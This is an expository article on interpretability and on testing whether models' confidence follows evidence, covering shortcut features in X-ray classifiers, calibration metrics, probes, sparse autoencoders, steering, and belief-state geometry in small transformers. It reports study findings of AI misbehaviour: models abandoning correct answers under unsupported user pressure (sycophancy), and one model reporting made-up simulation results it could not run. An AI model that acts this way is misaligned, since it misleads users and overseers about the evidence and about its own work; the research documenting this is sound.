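# Checking a Model's Reasoning from the Inside: Confidence, Similarity and Relevant Features

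## What would it mean to check a model's reasoning from the inside?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, with settings learned from examples. People usually judge a network by comparing its answers with the right ones on cases held back from training. Checking it from the inside means examining the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Anyone who has the network's files can record those numbers, but they come without labels, and much of the research field called interpretability consists of methods for working out what they encode. Applied to reasoning, these methods might show whether a network that gives right answers does so for good reasons.

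Chest X-rays provide a well-studied example of the bad kind. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so X-rays of patients with the condition often show a drain as well. A network can then score well by detecting the drain. The drain is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained an image network on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. Among test patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither, the network ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above a patient without one 99.5% of the time. Among those who had only one of the two, it did so 22.6% of the time, when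 guessing would give 50%. This failure matters because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so a doctor would need the network for patients without one.

The problem is older than today's networks. Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients probably did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

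More ordinary testing may not expose such a fault. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcuts can appear in images from outside hospitals, so a model can pass an external test by relying on them. Asking a language model to explain its reasoning is not fully reliable either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential news articles from a forecasting model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where the removal strongly affected the forecast, the model's written reasoning did not change to match.

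### Three checks

Good reasoning is hard to define for a network, but it should leave traces that a researcher can look for.

A network's confidence should follow the evidence. If a new scan favours a diagnosis, the network's probability for that diagnosis should rise by about as much as the strength of the evidence warrants. Bayesian updating gives the exact amount. A network fails this check if its confidence stays the same when the evidence changes, or jumps in response to irrelevant details.

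A network encodes each input as a pattern of internal numbers, called a representation. Inputs that are alike in the relevant way should also have similar representations. For example, two X-rays of the same condition should produce similar patterns even if they come from different scanners. If the patterns cluster by scanner instead, the network's answers may be wrong at a new hospital even if they were accurate at the old one.

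A model's decisions should also rest on relevant features. A model relies on a feature if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. Digitally erasing a chest drain from an X-ray, for example, should not change the diagnosis.

The drain network shows why one check cannot replace another. Statistically, a drain *is* evidence of a collapsed lung, so confidence that rises when a drain appears can look appropriate. Only the relevance check catches the network's reliance on the drain. Conversely, a network that uses only the lung passes the relevance check but may still output 99% because of a faint shadow. These checks aim for sufficient transparency, which is enough insight to test the properties on which trust in a given use depends. None of them requires complete transparency, which is an account of everything in the network that affects its behaviour.

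### What accuracy and calibration leave out

The usual scores do not check a model's reasoning. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it ignores confidence. Calibration measures how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the predictions to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% come true.

If 700 of 1,000 patients are ill and a model outputs "70% likely to be ill" for every patient, the model is perfectly calibrated even though it uses no information about any individual patient.

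The standard measure of calibration does not register the defect. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied to modern networks a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, so that predictions between 0.6 and 0.7, say, fall together, and then compares confidence with results inside each bin:

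$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc(B_m) is the fraction of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. All 1,000 patients fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gets the same result with a classifier that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on a finite sample, always forecasting the base rate can even get a better (lower) ECE than reporting the true probability of each case.

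A different score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does penalise the constant model. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, of one ill and one healthy patient drawn at random, the ill one has the higher predicted probability. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, while the constant model ties every time and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC partly because of the constant model.

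A second model could divide the same patients into two groups, giving 90% to 500 of them, of whom 450 are ill, and 50% to the other 500, of whom 250 are ill. Its ECE is again zero. Its accuracy is again 70%, because it is right about 450 people in the first group and 250 in the second, whether it classifies the second group as ill or healthy. Only its AUROC, about 0.74, shows that it has learned something about individuals. But AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the 90% is changed to 52% and the 50% to 51%, the AUROC stays at 0.74, although the model now gives nearly even odds to a group in which 90% are ill. With ten equal bins, the ECE rises to 0.185.

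Every number above would be the same whatever separates the two groups of 500, whether it is a shadow on the lung or a chest drain.

A model can be better calibrated if it uses the shortcut. Kina and Petersen point out that if patients with drains are ill more often in the training data, a model calibrated within each group has to give them a higher starting probability of disease. So on a test set where drains no longer went with disease, one of their classifiers was overconfident about patients with a drain and underconfident about patients without. Splitting the calibration score by group reveals the fault, but only if somebody has thought of drains and labelled them correctly. These labels can be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked closely at five X-rays from a widely used collection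 and found drains in three labelled "no drain".

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. Scores computed from outputs therefore miss this difference.

### Tools for reading and changing a network

A layer's **activation** is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Suppose one layer of an X-ray network produces three numbers per image (real layers produce hundreds or thousands), which average (3, 1, 0) for images with a drain and (1, 1, 0) for images without. The difference between the averages, (2, 0, 0), defines a **direction**, a line in the space of possible activations along which some property varies, in this case the presence of a drain. Much current work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode many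 concepts as directions.

A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to recover a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. In the toy layer, a probe for drains could learn the rule "drain if the first number exceeds 2". Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, and trained them to detect collapsed lungs. The last probe reached an AUROC of 0.839, but its probabilities were badly overconfident. Most probes are linear, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form it cannot recover.

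Probes find only what the researcher has labels for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, and they address a further nuisance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE takes an activation **x**, expands it into a longer list **h** that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds an approximation **x̂** from that list. Its training minimises

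$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1,$$

where the left-hand term penalises poor rebuilding and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the list, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of **h** is an **SAE feature**. The toy layer's three numbers might become twelve, the seventh of which is above zero only for images that contain tubes; a person or another model looks at those images and writes the label "tube". The label is a hypothesis. The list may also lack the concept one is after, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, caution.

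The remaining tools are interventions, deliberate changes made to see how the output changes. **Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. For example, adding (2, 0, 0) to the activation for an X-ray without a drain imitates a drain. If the predicted probability of a collapsed lung then goes up, the direction matters to the diagnosis. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) cites a study in which 190 people rated text from steered language models, and steering towards an emotion strengthened the emotion they perceived.

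**Patching** copies activations from one run of a network into another. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early component with its output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. The same swap in any of the network's first three blocks also flipped the prediction, which locates the stage at which those components determine which of the two sounds the network predicts.

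**Ablation** removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Fixing the first number in the toy layer at one value for every image removes the layer's only information about the drain, so a network that relied on that information should change its answers.

### From decodable to used

These tools yield evidence of very different strength. The weakest evidence is that a probe can decode a property from activations on data similar to the probe's training data. The evidence is stronger if the probe also works on new kinds of data. The strongest evidence is that changing the property inside the network changes the output as researchers had predicted.

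Decoding alone is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the probe can score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes this problem and describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. Second, the network can carry information it doesn't use. An X-ray shows the patient's build, the scanner's noise and the position of the arms, and some of this will pass through the layers, where a probe can find it whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

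Testing the probe on new data rules out some of these accidents. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked a language model whether prices were between two bounds, and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether each answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.955, but it fell to 0.627 when they changed the currency format, which has no bearing on the arithmetic. Another method, which tested whether the model had correctly computed the internal quantities it was known to use for the task, fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Signals that the network uses seem to predict more reliably on new data than signals that only correlate with correct answers, though the advantage was smaller or absent on tasks whose mechanism the researchers only partly understood.

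A probe can keep working on new data and still read information the model doesn't use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes recovered the depth of nesting, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in a string such as ([{}]). On longer and more deeply nested strings, the probes' estimates were inaccurate but still correlated with the true depth. Yet on the harder versions of the task, ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. The networks instead needed a single link through which each closing bracket draws information from its matching opener. Blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

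Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the ablated directions do play some part in computing where the link points, so it is safer to call them "not necessary" than "not used". These networks also have only two layers, but something similar appears at a larger scale. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts could steer four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, probes often decoded the relation reasonably well, but the directions had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

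A poor probe result also doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a property. In image networks trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in the middle layers that flipped the answer when patched, although probes could decode little about the count from them.

Interventions also have limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from some layer, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, because an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the alteration affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism,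 or that the effect would hold against an untested style of attack.

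## Does a model's confidence rise and fall with the evidence it is given?

A researcher can test whether a model's confidence follows the evidence without examining the model's internals, by adding, removing or weakening evidence in the prompt and comparing the model's confidence before and after. To judge the result, the researcher also needs to know how much the confidence should have changed, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

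The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis *H* is true divided by the probability that it is false. When evidence *E* arrives,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if *H* is true than if it is false. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a collapsed lung (odds of 1 to 1), and a radiologist reports one. If such a report is four times as likely when the lung has collapsed as when it hasn't, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A second radiologist's independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second report is a photocopy of the first, the probability should stay at 80%. A photocopy repeats the first report whether or not the lung has collapsed, so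 its likelihood ratio is 1.

The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the **weight of evidence**. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add their weights to the log-odds. With logarithms to base 10, each radiologist's report has a weight of 0.6 and the photocopy has a weight of 0. Log-odds are also better than probability for comparing updates, because the two reports carry the same weight even though the first raised the probability by 30 percentage points and the second by only 14.

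Much real evidence is only partly independent of other evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire service would tell him a little more than two copies of one paper, but less than two newspapers that had investigated separately.

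Several tests follow from the rule. The table starts each of them from 50%.

| Evidence added to the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| A confirming report | 4 | 80% |
| A weaker confirming report | 2 | 67% |
| A disconfirming report | 1/4 | 20% |
| Irrelevant text | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent confirming reports | 4 × 4 | 94% |
| A confirming report and a copy of it | 4 × 1 | 80% |
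| A confirming report and a weaker disconfirming one, in either order | 4 × 1/2 | 67% |

Some of these tests don't require knowing the likelihood ratios. Adding irrelevant text, repeating evidence or changing its order should not change the model's confidence. When new evidence supports or counts against a claim, a researcher who doesn't know its likelihood ratio can check only whether the confidence moves in the right direction.

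### True, false and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, ran most of these tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They took questions from three collections, SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics), each of which comes with a text that supports the right answer. From each text they made five altered versions:

- *incomplete* evidence, with about half the sentences removed
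- *contradictory* evidence, which adds negated versions of half the sentences to the original text
- *coincidental* evidence, which reaches the right answer through a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning
- *irrelevant* evidence, taken from another question
- *conflicting* evidence, in which a false counterpart replaces every sentence

Confidence was measured in three ways: the number the model states (verbal confidence), the probability it assigns to the words of its answer (token probability), and how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly (sampling). The table gives average verbal confidence, followed by accuracy.

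| Evidence | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-4o, TriviaQA | GPT-4o, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.24 |
| Original | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Incomplete | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
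| Contradictory | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Coincidental | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.20 |
| Conflicting | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.17 |

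Both models passed the simplest test, since the original text raised their confidence on every collection. They did worse with irrelevant text, which should not have affected confidence but lowered GPT-3.5's on SciQ from 0.85 to 0.71. When the irrelevant text came from a different collection, the results were closer to those with no evidence, so text on a related subject seems to distract the models more than text on an unrelated one.

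When GPT-3.5 was given conflicting evidence on GSM8K, its verbal confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.023. The other confidence measures rose too, token probability from 0.218 to 0.738 and sampling from 0.422 to 0.838. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the false text probably changed that answer, so the rise is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who can't solve a problem and is shown a worked solution might reasonably adopt its result and feel surer of it. A stricter test would measure the probability of the same answer before and after the evidence is given. The clearer fault is in the top row, where GPT-3.5 had no evidence and reported 74% confidence with an accuracy of about 8%.

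In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave the models pairs of texts that both contained the right answer to a SciQ question. One text in each pair was meant to be stronger evidence because it came from an authoritative source, gave more detail, was more recent or reported a controlled experiment. Stronger texts raised verbal confidence (p = 0.015) and sampling confidence (p = 0.038) but made no detectable difference to token probability (p = 0.758). Whether a model passes this test can therefore depend on how its confidence is measured. It is also debatable whether one text was stronger in some pairs, since an old measurement of water's boiling point is as good as a new one.

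These models are old. Both date from the first half of 2024, and recent models do far better on some tests of this kind.

### Partial and conflicting evidence

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) argues that giving a model only the first piece of the evidence it needs can make it more confidently wrong. Lathkar tested Claude Sonnet on 160 questions that each require three linked facts, such as a question about the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain ship. The model received some retrieved documents along with none, one, two or all three of the facts. The score was an AUROC, set up so that values above 0.5 were supposed to mean that the more confident answers were worse. It was 0.613 with no facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

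The score is only loosely connected to that claim. Lathkar inferred confidence from the wording of the answer, counting hedging phrases and named entities. Each question's label recorded whether a different retrieval method had originally done better on it. The labels stayed fixed as facts were added, so an answer that became correct kept its old label. With 160 questions, the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is about the size of the sampling error in a single score, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise after one fact. The effect is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

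Conflicting documents allow a cleaner test, because the total weight of evidence is the same whatever order the documents come in. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no".

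| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.456 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.825 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.714 | 0.168 |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first, with a gap ranging from 2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 19 for Phi-4. A 19-point gap seems hard to justify, although a slight preference for the first page could be reasonable because search engines try to rank the best result first.

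Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered confidence by an average of 0.048 when the incorrect page came second and 0.060 when it came first. But adding a correct page before an incorrect one made four of the six models more certain, even though their evidence was now mixed. This may be a mistake, but a model can also have good reason to become more certain. Suppose its training leads it to give the right answer a probability of 80%. An incorrect page with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 lowers that to 50%. Adding a correct page with a ratio of 4 should then bring it back to 80%.

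### What the model already knew

The same difficulty affects every test that uses real facts, because the model's training data usually covered the subject. If the model's confidence in a claim starts at 99%, a confirming report with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise it only to 99.7%, and a disconfirming report of the same weight should lower it only to 96%. A model whose confidence barely changes may therefore be updating correctly. GPT-4o answered 94% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any evidence, so supporting text should not have raised its confidence much, and it rose from 0.915 to 0.933. The supporting text may even have been in the training data, in which case it gave the model no new evidence.

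A researcher can deal with this by measuring the model's view beforehand. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of the sum 4 × 28 + 15, for which a calculator reports 137 (the correct answer is 127). They recorded the probabilities *q* that a model gave to different answers before it saw such a report, and the probabilities *p* it gave afterwards. For the proposed answer *v* and any other answer *y*, they describe the change as

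$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \text{effect of the report}.$$

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1, so that the earlier view counts once and in full. In nine models doing arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found values between 0.20 and 0.65. At *w* = 0.4, a model that had favoured one answer by 99 to 1 would start the new calculation favouring it by only about 6 to 1. The models kept more of their earlier view when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did. Part of the shortfall could be rational. If a faulty calculator tends to make the same plausible errors as the model, a plausible number from it is weaker evidence than an odd one.

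Another approach tests whether a model's updates are consistent with its own stated probabilities. *BASIL* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to those probabilities and compares the result with the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) correlates expected and observed updates across five model families and finds that larger and more capable models are more consistent. This approach accounts for the model's prior knowledge, but a model that consistently treats irrelevant facts as evidence could still pass.

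The most controlled way to test this is to invent the facts and state the likelihoods in the prompt. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generated imaginary worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the initial probability of every class and the probability of each experimental result for each class, so facts learned in training could not help or mislead it. When the models had to answer immediately, the newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. When they could write out their reasoning first, they came close to the exact probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

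In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it must be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built an exact version of the photocopy test. In each of their 2,976 invented cases, two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports should count as three if their errors are independent and as one if they are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence, they should count as 1.702 and 1.274 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and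 1.274, and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702 and 1.275.

Smaller models from the same companies did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as about 2.9 separate reports, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 86% instead of the correct 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports, on average, only about 28% of the correct weight. Shao and colleagues ran the two accurate models with some reasoning and the other two without, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. An instruction to count each source only once improved Haiku's probabilities when the reports were copies, but when the reports were independent it made the probabilities from Haiku and the two accurate models worse.

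These tests show that good models can do the calculation when they are given the numbers. Real evidence rarely comes with a stated likelihood ratio, so a model that does the calculation perfectly may still misjudge how much evidence a web page provides.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) came closer to ordinary conditions in *What Counts as Evidence?*, which uses invented scenarios where two sources with different track records disagree. They asked 13 models which source was more reliable and, separately, which account they would support. Then they swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which account it supported. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time and always supported its account. Other models fell in between. The swap shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points and GPT-5.4's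 by 6.

GPT-5.4's choices did shift by 70 points depending on whether the reports rested on independent observations, so a model can evidently respond to one property of evidence but not to another. But because the models had to pick a side, the experiment would miss a change in confidence too small to alter the choice.

### Pressure and repetition

A user who insists that an answer is wrong without giving a reason offers little evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model defers to users more than it should. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4–11% of their answers, and asserting a false answer made them change 15–34%.

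A model is sometimes right to defer to a user, because users sometimes know better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. According to the paper, how much weight to give a user's claimed expertise depends on the system's role and the stakes.

Even so, some results are hard to explain as a response to evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. A bare statement of the wrong answer swayed them in 57.9% of cases on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. If the models were weighing evidence, an expert's endorsement should count for at least as much as an unsupported assertion. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism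 Modulate Change* (2025) compared how much a model's confidence changed after advice with how much an ideal Bayesian observer's would. The model's changes were 2.58 times too large when the advice opposed its answer and 1.095 times too large when the advice supported it.

A model that gives in to persuasion can also be confident in its new answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions from three collections and replied to its answers with persuasive messages. The model's calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence increased, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

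Repeating a statement can also lead a model to rate it as truer. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models social media feeds in which one post recurred, then had them rate how true statements were. The repeats were copies that added no evidence, so they should have had no effect. But Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statement as truer, by more than a general effect of familiarity would explain. Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated statements higher ratings of every kind, including how interesting they were, which suggests a response to familiarity. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings.

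A model that never changed its answer would pass all of these pressure tests. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore separates pressure independence, which means giving the same answer whatever authority the user claims, from evidence responsiveness, and points out that a model can resist pressure while ignoring the context it is given. A test of either property has to measure both, for example by pairing each unsupported objection with one that contains a real proof.

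A model influenced in this way may also give an answer that conflicts with its own assessment. Kawada and Kellis asked models, in separate trials, to check a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer in view. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the invalid answers they correctly rejected when asked to check them. A model's judgment of a piece of evidence when questioned can therefore differ from what determines its answer, and comparing prompts and outputs doesn't show where in the network the difference arises.

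## Can a belief that follows the evidence be found inside a network?

To judge whether a belief inside a network is right, a researcher has to know what the network ought to believe. For most real questions, nobody knows this exactly. For example, there is no agreed probability that a language model should assign to a news story, given its training data. Researchers have therefore trained very small networks on artificial data. They design the random process that produces the data, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities after every symbol and compare them with what they find in the activations. They can also generate so much data that the network can't do well by memorising it.

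A "belief" here is just a set of probabilities that the activations encode. The hard part is showing that the network uses them.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer has to infer the state from the symbols.

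One of these processes, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. Suppose it stays in its current state 70% of the time and moves to each of the others 15% of the time. Each state has a favourite symbol, which it emits 60% of the time, and it emits each of the other two 20% of the time. An observer who knows all this starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The process may then move, so before the next symbol they relax to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A second A takes them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, while a B would take them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The general rule is

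$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other and emitting the symbol *x*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle (the general term is a simplex). A corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Plotting the correct belief after every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the same three updates apply over and over.

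The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, with no states or triangles in its training. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer for every input sequence. They used linear regression, a form of probe, to find the fixed weights *W* and offsets *c* that best turned each activation *a* into the correct belief, *b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*. The resulting points reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

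A regression with 64 inputs has a lot of freedom, so it might have produced the fractal from any inputs. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, pairing each sequence with the belief belonging to another. The target was the same fractal, but the regression now put every point near the centre of the triangle. In another control, a regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

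A test on a second process showed that the network encodes more than its next prediction. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But the regression recovered these beliefs only from the activations of all the layers combined.

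Shai and colleagues point out that they found the beliefs without testing how the network updates them.

### How the updating works

Updating by Bayes' rule is sequential because each update starts from the result of the last one, whereas a transformer works on all positions at once. Its attention step gives each position a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step (MLP) then processes each position separately.

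Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, showed how a one-layer transformer gets around this on Mess3. Attention calculates a correction from each symbol separately, reduces it according to the symbol's age and adds up the results. With the probabilities above, an A raises the probability of its state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. The correction is multiplied by 0.55 for an A one step back and by 0.30 for an A two steps back. After three As, the estimated probability is 0.83, slightly above the correct 0.79. After a long run of As, it approaches 0.93, when the correct value is 0.82. The activations after attention therefore form a fractal of the wrong shape, which the MLP then reshapes into the right one.

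Piotrowski and colleagues derived the discount from the process itself. It is 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the probability of moving to a particular other state (0.15 here). If *x* is more than 1/3, the discount is negative, so older symbols should count alternately for and against a state. Attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with a single attention unit (or "head") should fail on such a process. It did, and adding a second head fixed the problem. A regression alone could hardly have produced this result. But the theory fits less well when each state emits its own symbol more than about 60% or less than about 20% of the time, and it doesn't explain how the MLP does the bending.

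Small transformers can also be very accurate. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested them on tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, each sequence gradually reveals a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, far too many to memorise. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each should have a probability of 25%, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Over all positions, the transformer's uncertainty was off by an average of 0.003 bits.

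On hidden Markov models with five states, the average error was 0.000075 bits at the length used in training and 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second transformer of nearly the same size to compare architectures. Its error was 0.049 bits, so the first transformer's extreme precision depends on the set-up. A network of similar size without attention did much worse, with an error of 0.4 bits.

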